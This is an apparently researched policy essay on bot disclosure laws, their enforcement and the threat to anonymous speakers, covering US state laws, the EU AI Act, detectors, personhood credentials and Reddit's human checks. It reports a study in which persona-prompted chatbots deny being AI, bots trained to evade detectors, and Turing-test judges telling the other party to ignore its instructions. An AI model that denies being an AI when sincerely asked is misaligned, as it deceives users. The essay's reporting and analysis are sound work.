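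Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the business would have to address their safety and privacy concerns, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The group included the attorneys general of California, Kentucky and Pennsylvania (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Their filing was not a lawsuit and left the states free to object to a sale later. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the company from selling its users' conversations (TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026)).

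Lack of interest in chatbots is unlikely to be why California's attorney general has ignored the bot law, given the state's part in this. A state has more reason to use its lawyers' time on injured children than on an unlabelled account, and general consumer law lets it pursue the injury without proving the two kinds of intent that the bot law requires.

### Stronger remedies in newer laws

Legislatures have given most newer disclosure laws a clear enforcer. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), another law firm's survey, found that at least six states had passed new chatbot laws that year. It reported that state authorities enforced every chatbot law then in effect and could seek a penalty for each violation.

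California broke with that pattern in SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets people sue an operator themselves if its violation of the law injures them. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

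| Law | Who can sue or impose a fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law, through the Unfair Competition Law | Public lawyers | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| The same | Private people who lost money or property | The money they lost |
| California's AB 410 (never enacted) | Public lawyers | $1,000 per violation |
| California's SB 243 | People injured by a violation | At least $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees |
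| Utah's 2024 AI law | The attorney general and the consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed | The attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation |

These figures are the penalties the laws allow and don't show how often anyone has imposed them. The December 2026 searches did not cover suits under SB 243, or enforcement of the disclosure rules in Utah, Maine, Germany or the European Union.

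A clear remedy seems to bring more cases. The California Senate Appropriations Committee warned in its review of AB 410 that the new penalty might lead to lawsuits "that otherwise would not have been commenced". The provision in SB 243 for lawyers' fees should have a similar effect, because it lets lawyers afford to take cases worth only a few thousand dollars to the client.

SB 243 still requires plaintiffs to show an injury. Someone who confided in an unlabelled companion chatbot for months, and paid for the subscription believing that a person was replying, can point to the money and perhaps the distress. A user who noticed the mistake after ten minutes may have been misled in the same way, but will find it harder to show a court that the missing label harmed them.

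## How enforcing a bot law can expose anonymous people

A bot label doesn't reveal who runs an account, but investigating a missing label usually requires identifying that person. No one is known to have lost their anonymity because of a bot disclosure law, though prosecutors have rarely used these laws.

### From a complaint to a name

Lamo and Calo imagine a Twitter account that posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One of them, who is running for re-election, notices that the account keeps replying to his followers with variations on the same complaint about his record. He suspects a bot and refers the matter to a local prosecutor under a law that requires election bots to disclose themselves. If the account belongs to the retired teacher who types every post about the mayor by hand, the case might go like this:

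1. The prosecutor reads the account. The posts are frequent and repetitive, which fits a bot but also fits a retired person with a grievance.
2. She can't question or charge an account, so she demands the owner's details from the platform. It may have an email address, a telephone number and a list of internet addresses.
3. If none of these identifies anyone, she asks the internet provider which customer was using the address.
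4. She contacts the teacher, who explains that no software was involved and shows her some drafts.
5. She closes the file.

The teacher has broken no law, but local officials now know who the mayor's critic is. Coming forward at the start would have shortened the investigation, but the teacher would still have lost anonymity. If the account had been a bot, its owner would have lost anonymity too, for leaving off a label that didn't have to name anyone.

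Lamo and Calo conclude that "virtually every instance of enforcement will involve unmasking". That is too strong for bots that sell things, since a company like Noom trades under its own name, but it is much closer to the truth for pseudonymous accounts. They also acknowledge that it is hard to see how the First Amendment would permit this unmasking, or how anyone could enforce the law without it.

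California's 2018 law gives prosecutors more reason to identify people, because they have to prove what the operator intended. The teacher would have good defences under that law, since the account isn't a bot and a hobby is probably not a business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But a prosecutor can start investigating without having a winning case. The teacher's best argument against a demand for their name may come from First Choice, where the Supreme Court reasoned that donors start hesitating as soon as an official asks for their names.

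### Accusations as a tactic

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on bot labels, Jamie Williams focuses on platforms rather than prosecutors and warns of a "heckler's veto", in which people silence a speaker simply by complaining. A law invites this if it makes platforms act on reports of suspected bots, as California's bill would have done before that duty was dropped. Users already abuse platforms' own rules in the same way, and Williams lists Muslim civil rights leaders, pro-democracy activists in Vietnam and Black Lives Matter activists among the targets. Those cases did not involve bot reports, so they show that people misuse reporting systems but not how often they would misuse one for bots.

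Accusing someone of being a bot is especially useful to a harasser because the accusation needs no evidence and is hard to answer. The accused person can only deny it, which a bot could also do, whereas someone accused of copying a photograph can produce the original.

Williams expects platforms to respond by asking the owners of suspected accounts for identification, partly to make sure that one person isn't running many of them. This is dangerous for some people. Williams names survivors of domestic violence, transgender people, and drag performers who keep their legal names private for safety. If they refuse to identify themselves, they may have to accept the bot label or, on a platform that bans bots, lose the account.

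Lamo and Calo suggest penalties for trying to silence someone by falsely reporting them as a bot. This might deter a candidate from reporting fifty critics he knows are real people. It would not deter a mayor who honestly mistakes a teacher for a bot, and penalizing honest mistakes would discourage people from reporting actual bots.

### Why honest accusations go wrong

Even a good detector can wrongly flag many people if people greatly outnumber bots. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 5% of them are bots. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people. It therefore flags 47,500 of the 50,000 bots and 47,500 of the 950,000 people, so a flagged account is as likely to be a person as a bot.

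Reducing the error rate helps a great deal:

| Share of people wrongly flagged | Bots flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 1% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 47,500 | 950 | 98% |

The result also depends on how common bots are. If only 1% of the accounts were bots, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of people would flag 9,500 bots and 9,900 people.

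In most civil cases, the state has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In the first row of the table, a flag alone doesn't meet that standard, because a flagged account is equally likely to belong to a bot or a person. In the second row it does, although one flagged account in six belongs to a person. Running the same detector again might not clear that person, because someone who posts like a bot one day probably does so the next.

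### How accurate detectors and judges are

Recent tests suggest that real detectors are less accurate than the one in this example. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a mock social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions on subjects such as a wealth tax without alerting a detector. Each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected of being bots.

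Of the thirty accounts that received exactly one report, as the mayor's critic did, only 47% were bots, and the rest belonged to people. Of the seven accounts with four reports, 86% were bots. More reports are better evidence only if they are independent, and a politician can easily find three supporters to repeat a complaint.

Pooling the reports, with more weight given to the people who judged best, produced a list of suspects that was 67% bots. AI detectors trained on older data did worse. Only 35 to 56% of the accounts they flagged were bots, even though about half of all accounts in the sample were bots. One detector flagged every account. The most precise one caught 60% of the bots but, based on the published figures, also wrongly flagged about half of the people.

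Combining human reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone. Training the detectors on data from the same experiment also improved them considerably, but a platform facing a new campaign has no such data. The experiment had only 86 active participants, and its bots were built to escape detection, so cruder bots should be easier to catch.

Standard tests can make detectors look better than they are. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that researchers should compare bots with harmless people who post just as often, instead of with randomly chosen users. The paper also warns that a detector that learns from its own past decisions can absorb its mistakes and end up suppressing legitimate minority voices, and it recommends sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

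#### Could the teacher simply talk to the prosecutor?

A conversation through the account would reveal no name, but sounding human is no longer good evidence of being human.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers to play 1,023 games of a three-party Turing test. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then had to choose which was human. The most convincing system was GPT-4.5 with instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Judges chose it as the human in 73% of its games, and so mistook the real person for the machine, even though that person was trying to seem human.

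Without the invented personality, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, and the 1960s program ELIZA won 23%. Judges did best when they said something strange or tried a command such as telling the other party to ignore its instructions. Judges who knew more about language models did not do consistently better. A prosecutor could take longer than five minutes, but GPT-4.5 is well behind the models available at the end of 2026.

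People don't reliably pass as human even when nobody is competing with them. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges accepted real participants as human only 66% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected a test in Finnish to be harder for a model, but the judges' final answers were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, with three undecided.

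People may find it easier to tell a human from a bot by voice. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%, so replacing the human judges with any of these models would have made the decisions less accurate. A telephone call might therefore help the teacher a little, but anyone in town who recognised the voice would know who was speaking.

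Software that looks for AI-written text is a poor substitute for any of this. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Those figures are old, but the main problem is that even an accurate detector examines the wording and not the account. It could correctly flag the nurse who has a language model disguise her style, and miss a network of bots that only repost what people have written.

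### Keeping the name out of the investigation

A court could require the prosecutor to notify the account's owner and produce evidence of a violation before it orders a platform to name anyone, as the Dendrite test does in private lawsuits. Notice alone would let the owner hire a lawyer to object without giving the state a name.

Evidence is harder to get in a bot case than in a libel case. The disputed words in a libel case are public, and a judge can often decide whether they are defamatory without knowing who wrote them. A bot violation depends on how someone produced the words, and the account's owner usually has the best evidence of that. The Delaware court excused Cahill from proving what his critic knew. If a court excused a prosecutor from proving that an account was automated, it would have very little of the case left to test.

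A judge could at first limit the prosecutor to records that don't identify the account's owner, such as when the posts arrived and whether they came through the platform's app or through an interface for software. Nobody can type replies to 300 people in a minute, so an account that does this is automated. Other cases are less clear, because people also use scheduling software and an AI agent can operate an ordinary app at a human pace. If the judge required strong evidence of automation before ordering the platform to identify the owner, anonymous people would be protected and crude bots would be caught, but more sophisticated bots would be missed. That seems acceptable, particularly since a sophisticated operator has probably given the platform a false name.

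The legislature would have to write this protection into the statute. If it made violations a crime and left the procedure to the courts, a grand jury might get the name under the much weaker standard that applied to Glassdoor's reviewers.

The statute could also tell courts to treat an account as human until the state proves otherwise. The state normally has to prove its case, but an express presumption would stop a judge from treating the owner's silence as an admission that the account is a bot. The presumption would have to apply when the prosecutor asks for the subpoena, because by trial the teacher's name is already in the file. Its weakness is that it would also protect convincing bots.

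Lamo and Calo propose that a platform or a trusted third party could certify that an account belongs to a human without using a real name. They acknowledge that a prosecutor would not have to believe the certificate and could keep investigating until she had the person's name. If a legislature made the certificate binding, the platform would decide who had complied with the law, and an operator could get around it by passing one check and then switching the bot back on. Lamo and Calo also foresee bots that call in a person whenever someone challenges them.

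A judge could instead review the evidence in private. The teacher would appear under a pseudonym and show the judge drafts or the editing history of a few posts. The judge could then rule that a human runs the account, and the prosecutor would never see the teacher's name. American courts already let some people sue under false names, and Lamo and Calo list the factors federal appeals courts consider, including the risk of retaliation and whether the case challenges the government. But the Supreme Court has never settled when people may sue this way.

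Private review is probably the best of these remedies for a disputed case, because a judge can look at how the posts were written. But an innocent author must still identify themselves to an official, and in a small town that judge may know the mayor. A lawyer may also cost more than the account is worth to its owner. First Choice is a reason for caution here too, since a promise of confidentiality did not cure the injury when donors feared the office that would hold their names. A judge from another county would be less frightening than the prosecutor, but the prosecutor could fairly object to evidence she can't examine.

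### Proving personhood without saying who

Cryptography could let people prove they are human without identifying themselves even to the judge. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else.

First, the teacher enrols with an issuer, which might be a government or a private organisation. The issuer checks something software can't easily fake, such as a passport or a visit in person, and makes sure the teacher doesn't already have one of its credentials. It then puts a credential on the teacher's phone. The issuer may know the teacher's name, but it doesn't learn where the teacher uses the credential.

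In the second stage, a website requests proof. The phone responds with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the website verify a statement without receiving any other information. Here the statement is roughly "I hold a valid credential from this issuer". The website doesn't see the credential, so it can't identify which of the issuer's thousands or millions of holders sent the proof.

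The website also needs to stop one person from signing up repeatedly. In a common design, the phone calculates a code from a secret number in the credential and the website's name. The teacher always gets the same code on that website, so the website can detect a second account. The code is different on another website, and nobody can work backwards from either code to the credential. Adler and colleagues require this privacy to hold even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

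The system depends on AI being unable to appear in person or break the cryptography. It also hides only the credential. A platform may still have the teacher's internet address from ordinary use, and a subpoena can force the platform to hand it over.

The more serious limitation for a bot law is that the credential proves only that a person obtained access to the account, while the law depends on whether a person wrote the posts. Every bot has a human operator who could enrol. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could verify a dating profile and then let an AI run it. A prosecutor who suspects the teacher could accept the credential as genuine and still want to know who writes the posts.

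Credentials work much better against false crowds, which bot labels hardly affect. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account per credential, a developer who wants a thousand fake residents to support a stadium can get only five accounts without help. To get the rest, the developer has to recruit other people or buy their credentials.

#### What can go wrong

Buying these credentials may not be difficult. Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep bots out, and bot operators pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each one. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" if a website lets people use one credential for many accounts. Limits on each credential, expiry dates and repeated checks make this less profitable. But each repeated check inconveniences honest users and gives a dishonest website a chance to trick them into uploading an identity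 document.

Issuers would also gain a lot of power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a corrupt issuer could create people who don't exist. Having several issuers gives people a choice, but it also lets each person hold more credentials. Adler and colleagues also recommend outside audits. Two of their three lead authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, is also behind a commercial system called World ID. The paper doesn't endorse any particular design, however.

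Some people could not get a credential. The paper cites an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Others will lose a phone or have identity documents that no longer match their circumstances.

Even a voluntary credential puts pressure on people who don't want one. Once most honest users can easily prove that they are human, readers start to wonder about those who haven't. Economists call this unraveling, and Adler and colleagues welcome it as a way to expose untrustworthy AI agents. But it would cast just as much suspicion on a teacher who objects to such checks on principle. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers might discount what unverified people write or even treat it as disinformation.

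A state that required people to get a credential before posting would have to justify the requirement under Watchtower, where the Court objected partly to making people notify the government before they speak. A credential that hides the person's name answers the objection about anonymity but not the one about prior notice. If a platform adopts the same requirement voluntarily, the First Amendment generally doesn't apply.

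### Reddit's human checks

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask suspicious accounts to confirm that a human runs them. Reddit chooses which accounts to ask based on signs of automation, such as how quickly an account writes, according to the technology news site Slashdot. Huffman said that such requests would be rare. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that accounts that fail may face restrictions.

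PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes three kinds of check. Passkeys, the lightest, require a physical action on a device, such as using a fingerprint reader. This suggests that a human was present but doesn't show whether the same person controls other accounts. A biometric service such as World ID is meant to show that each account has a different person behind it, without collecting names. Huffman called government identification "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" method, for use only where the law requires it.

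He also promised that no system would reveal a user's identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to an outside company, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. If that works as described, the teacher could pass the check and stay anonymous, which no bot disclosure law has offered so far. But the result of Reddit's check would not bind a prosecutor.

Reddit's rule is also easier on people who write with AI. The company wants a live human behind each account and lets individual forums decide whether to allow AI-written posts. The nurse who disguises her style would pass, although AB 410 as introduced might have treated her account as a bot. Reddit puts an "[App]" label on permitted automation. PPC Land points out that a moderator who uses a script for routine tasks could receive this label despite writing every comment by hand.

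Many users disliked the plan. One said that Instagram had wrongly flagged her as a bot and had not restored her account even after she sent videos of herself. Others feared malicious reports, because Reddit said it would treat even informal comments calling an account a bot as evidence. PPC Land found no specific safeguard against such reports in Huffman's announcement. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, so if even 1% of those removals were mistakes, 1,000 people would lose their accounts daily.

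Other rules are making it harder to use Reddit without identification. In October 2026 the company said that people would have to log in even to read the site, partly to reduce automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). In December Reddit announced age checks for users it believes to be under 18, after introducing similar checks in Britain, the European Union, Australia and Brazil, according to Sanders's *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement* (2026). Reddit said that most users would not need to verify their age, but many users threatened to leave if they had to show government identification, and some objected to Persona, the company Reddit chose as its partner.

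Age laws and bot laws have different purposes, but a platform that already pays a company to check documents can cheaply have it check suspected bot accounts too. The teacher's anonymity would then depend on what records that company keeps. If it stored a copy of the document and could match it to the account, a prosecutor could subpoena the company for the teacher's name, which Reddit had taken care not to learn.

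## Other ways to write the duty, with the evasion and overreach of each

The retired teacher risks exposure because a prosecutor who wants to know how someone wrote a public post has to identify the writer. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by regulating something else, such as a shop's conversations with its customers or the design of the chatbot. Several legislatures have done so since California passed its 2018 law. Each version lets operators evade the duty in a different way and catches different innocent people.

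### A duty to answer when asked

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) required anyone who used generative AI in dealings covered by the state's consumer protection laws to disclose it if the other person asked. People in licensed occupations had to disclose it at the start, whether or not the client asked.

In 2025 legislators narrowed both duties. The current text, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires a business to tell customers whether they are dealing with a human or an AI only if they make a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. A licensed professional has to disclose the use of AI without being asked only in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect health data or give legal advice. The 2024 text required notice at the start of an interaction only from licensed occupations, although Cooley describes it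 as requiring notice at the start of every interaction. The changes also postponed the law's automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

Utah will not penalise a business for failing to tell a user who asks that they are talking to an AI, if the AI discloses this at the outset and throughout the conversation. The law therefore encourages businesses to label their AI without requiring them to.

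The duty is easy to escape when customers don't suspect they are talking to a bot. Someone who writes "Emma, are you in the office today?" to a furniture shop's chatbot probably has not made a clear request, and someone who is sure that Emma is a person will never make one. Gausen and colleagues, who favour a duty of this kind, acknowledge this weakness. Their example is a scam that uses a cloned voice to impersonate a kidnapped relative. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the caller is software.

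In return, Utah's law covers very little speech that it shouldn't. The haiku bot and the mayor's critic sell nothing, so they don't have to answer the question. Enforcement is also unlikely to expose an anonymous author. An inspector can ask the shop's chatbot directly, and if it replies that Emma is human, the inspector can ask the shop for its records.

A state could extend the same duty to political accounts. The duty would be easier to defend there than a general labeling requirement because it mainly punishes false answers. But it would not help the teacher much, since a suspicious prosecutor would not have to believe a truthful denial.

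### Whether chatbots admit to being AI

A duty to answer works only if the software answers truthfully. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on six models that converse in text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's V3. They asked each model whether it was an AI or a human, in twenty different wordings. Before each question, the model received one of four kinds of instruction, like those a deployer might write:

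- a neutral one, such as "You are a helpful assistant"
- a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane
- a persona with an order never to break character
- a persona with an order never to say that it is an AI.

The researchers used 35 instructions, counting rewordings and longer versions. They ran every combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into clear admissions, claims to be human and evasions, and only clear admissions counted as disclosure. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions by hand and disagreed with two.

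With a neutral instruction, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. The exception, Hume's EVI, did so much less often. Giving the models a persona reduced the rate to under 50% for most of them. One replied, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." Telling them to stay in character reduced the rate further, and telling them not to mention being an AI brought it below 1.5% for every text model.

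Longer descriptions of a persona's hobbies and manner of speaking also generally lowered the disclosure rate, although they included no instructions for answering questions about identity. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model always to disclose that it is an AI when asked, but another instruction told it to hide this, the rate stayed below 25% and was often zero.

Two of the models, GPT-4o and EVI, can also talk. The researchers asked them the questions in six synthetic voices, running 42,000 spoken tests per model. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in writing, while EVI's results were mixed. A company that has checked its written chatbot therefore can't assume that the same model will disclose that it is an AI on the telephone.

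For a law like Utah's, the persona results matter most. A deployer who orders a chatbot to deny being an AI does so knowingly. But the furniture shop might only tell its chatbot that it is Emma, a cheerful 28-year-old, and never think about what it will say if someone asks whether it is an AI. The shop would still be responsible for a false answer, because Utah's disclosure duty does not depend on intent. The law also doesn't let a business defend itself against a consumer protection claim by pointing out that the AI made the statement.

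Each test in the experiment was a single question in English, whereas a real customer might ask again. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Gausen and colleagues think developers could stop chatbots from hiding that they are AI by using methods they already use against harmful output. A developer could train a model to treat honesty about being an AI as a rule that no deployer can change, or add a filter that recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is an AI and blocks an evasive reply. The researchers also considered a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always make a chatbot identify itself, but rejected it because only people who had heard of it would be protected and attackers would know exactly which response to disable.

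### Chatbots that deal with consumers

Maine's 2025 law requires disclosure even if the customer doesn't ask. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) cover anyone who uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer. If a reasonable consumer might think they were dealing with a human, the business must clearly notify them that they are not. A violation also breaks the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act (FindLaw, *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD*), which, Cooley notes, gives private people a limited right to sue.

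Maine would require Emma's owner to label her even if the owner didn't intend to deceive anyone. California's 2018 law probably doesn't apply to her, because it covers only bots used with intent to mislead.

The shop can best avoid the duty by arguing that everyone knows a chat window is software. This argument will get stronger as people get used to chatbots, so the duty will shrink even if the statute doesn't change. That is mostly reasonable, since labels add little when people already know what they are talking to. But the customers who still think Emma is a person will tend to be those with the least experience of chatbots, and a test based on a reasonable consumer may not protect them.

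Maine's wording is also broad because "any other computer technology" could include the program that sends a dentist's appointment reminders signed "Sarah, Patient Care". Few people would call that a serious deception. But the law burdens free speech only slightly, because it applies only to trade, where courts already allow states to require businesses to disclose plain facts. The dentist can add a disclosure to the reminder or remove Sarah's name.

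The law is less clear about the mattress company's forty fake customers. A person who reads a review isn't obviously "engaging with" the reviewer, so a court might decide that the statute covers only conversations. A prosecutor could use false advertising law instead.

None of this requires anyone to give their real name. A novelist who sells books under a pen name and uses a chatbot to answer buyers would have to disclose the chatbot but could keep the pen name.

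### Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play. California's SB 243 covers systems that give adaptive, human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours.

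New York passed a similar law in 2025 that requires a notice to all users at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law does not define when one interaction ends and another begins. The penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

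By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, all of which require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Their comparison, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, lists the New York, California and Hawaii laws as already in effect and the other nine as starting in 2027. But another law firm's guide, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, gives 1 October 2026 as the start date for Connecticut's law.

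Most people who open a companion app presumably know that it is software, so the notice will seldom correct a mistake. The repeated reminders make more sense as protection against emotional attachment, which people can feel even when they know what the chatbot is. The state would then have a different interest to defend in court, and it would need more than evidence that people believe labels. The burden is light, though, since a reminder every three hours might interrupt an evening of role-play once.

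The exceptions are the easiest way to evade these laws. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that serve a business purpose or some other narrow function, so a company could present a friendly companion as a customer service assistant. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Georgia and Washington anticipated this and cover customer service bots that sustain a relationship over several interactions. The laws do much less about romance scammers. A scammer whose bot poses as a woman on a dating site won't add the notice, and the victim doesn't know there is an operator to complain about.

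Washington also requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states have this rule only for minors. The rule is aimed at lies, but it could also restrict fiction. If an adult asked for a detective story, for example, the chatbot might not be allowed to play a suspect who swears that he is human and not an android. Under Gausen and colleagues' scheme, the chatbot could play the suspect but would have to drop the role if the user sincerely asked whether it was an AI. Washington's regulators or courts could adopt the same distinction.

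The danger to anonymity is mainly to chatbot users, since these labels don't reveal who operates a chatbot and the operators are mostly companies. Ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection, which a company can't apply without some idea of who is a minor. Most of the laws apply when the provider knows or has reason to know a user's age. Colorado also requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate it. Georgia does too, but only when the effort is proportionate to the risk that the user will reach sexually explicit content.

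### New York's age checks

New York took this much further with a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that chatbots may not use with people under 18. The list includes plainly harmful features, such as encouraging suicide, but also ordinary parts of conversation, such as flattery, personal opinions, and reminders of private matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

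The law's banned features include any output suggesting that the chatbot is a human being, real or fictional, even if the output carries a label. Read literally, the law would stop a general-purpose chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a 16-year-old's history homework, even though nobody involved believes Lincoln is answering. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

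The law also covers most general assistants, not just companion apps, because it applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts chatbots for customer service, research and technical help only if they can't respond on other topics.

In practice, every user gets the child's version until proven an adult, as Brinsa (2026) puts it in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but a company can't avoid the restrictions by never asking users' ages. Section 1801 allows the restricted features only if the operator has also used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. The Business Council of New York State objected to this combination in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier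 version of the bill, and both provisions are in the signed text.

The statute gives some protection to people who don't want to identify themselves. A company must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without a government identity document or let the user stay anonymous to the company. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, mentions only the first alternative. Because either is enough, a company could comply by offering a face scan, which needs no government document but shows the company the user's face. The company must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it, so there should usually be nothing left to subpoena.

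The duty to delete the information is permanent, but the duty to offer a choice of methods applies only to the extent that the state's rules on age checks are not yet in effect. New York published final rules in 2026 for its law on addictive social media feeds, and the chatbot law uses the methods approved there. Whether adults keep an anonymous option will depend on those rules once they take effect.

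The nurse who has a language model disguise her writing style could probably avoid the age check, because the child's version can still rewrite a paragraph in flat prose. But someone who wants a chatbot to remember last week's conversation about a violent husband must prove their age, and may have better reasons than most people to avoid a face scan.

New York would no doubt defend the checks by citing Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Texas age-check case. But that decision concerned material that is obscene for minors, which flattery and personal opinions are not. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. New York's rules on sexual content look fairly safe, but its rule on opinions looks very hard to defend.

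### The EU's design duty

The European Union's AI Act puts the duty on the provider. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

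The Act requires no notice if it would be obvious from the context, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", that they are dealing with an AI system. This test is close to Maine's, and the duty will shrink in the same way as people get used to chatbots. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. A police force may therefore run a chatbot without disclosing that it is one, but a private citizen who builds one may not.

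A shop that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name can be the chatbot's provider, even if another company trained the model. So Article 50(1) does not clearly require the model's developer to follow Gausen and colleagues' recommendation to make the model admit to being an AI whatever a deployer tells it. If a provider builds in a notice and a deployer hides it, the deployer does not seem to break Article 50(1), though it may break consumer law.

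The duty has no exception for art, so it applies to an artist whose bot chats with followers and leaves them to wonder whether it is human. An account that only posts, as @MagicRealismBot did, may fall outside the duty because it doesn't interact with anyone directly. Article 50 is more lenient about deepfakes. A later paragraph lets the maker of an evidently artistic or satirical work disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

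A design duty helps protect anonymity because officials can inspect a product without finding out who used it, and most providers are companies that trade openly. This advantage disappears when the provider is a hobbyist who runs a home-made bot under a pseudonym.

### Making platforms label

Platforms can detect signs of automation that readers can't, and regulators can usually enforce rules against them. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the German states that took effect in November 2020, gives platforms part of the duty. Section 18(3) requires people who post automated content on social networks to label it if the account looks like a person's. Section 93(4) requires the networks to ensure that the labels appear, but exempts networks with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany.

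The German rule expressly counts content as automated even when the software only sends something that a person prepared in advance. The retired teacher, who writes a week's posts on Sunday and lets software publish them, would have to attach a notice to each one falsely stating that a program had created it as well as sent it.

An operator can avoid the German label by having a person press "send". The nurse doesn't need the label either, because she posts by hand, even though a language model wrote most of her text.

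US Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act in 2018 and again in 2019. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission would have required social media companies to make users disclose any automated program intended to "impersonate or replicate human activity". The companies would also have needed a process for identifying and verifying automated accounts. The bill would have barred candidates and political parties from using bots that pose as people. Neither version came to a vote in the full Senate.

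"Replicate human activity" is very broad, since posting, liking and replying are all things that humans do. Scheduling software does them too.

Platform duties are the hardest on anonymous people, because a company responsible for missing labels has reason to demand proof from doubtful accounts or remove them. German law already requires more identification. Section 18 of the Interstate Media Treaty makes most online publications that are not purely personal give a name and address, much like the Los Angeles ordinance that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in Talley v. California.

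### What these definitions miss

All these laws need a way to separate bots from people who use software, and operators can arrange their work around whatever line the legislature draws. Utah's definition of generative AI requires "limited or no human oversight". A company that pays someone to click "approve" on each of Emma's answers could argue that Emma isn't generative AI. If Utah deleted those words, the law would close that gap but would also cover people who check every sentence before sending it. Hybrid accounts, which mix a person's writing with software's, cause this problem in every version of the duty.

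Foreign operators are a simpler problem. New York lets its attorney general sue people outside the state, and the EU's duty applies to foreign providers that sell there. These rules work against companies that want customers in New York or Germany, but do little against people who have no assets there and don't use their own names.

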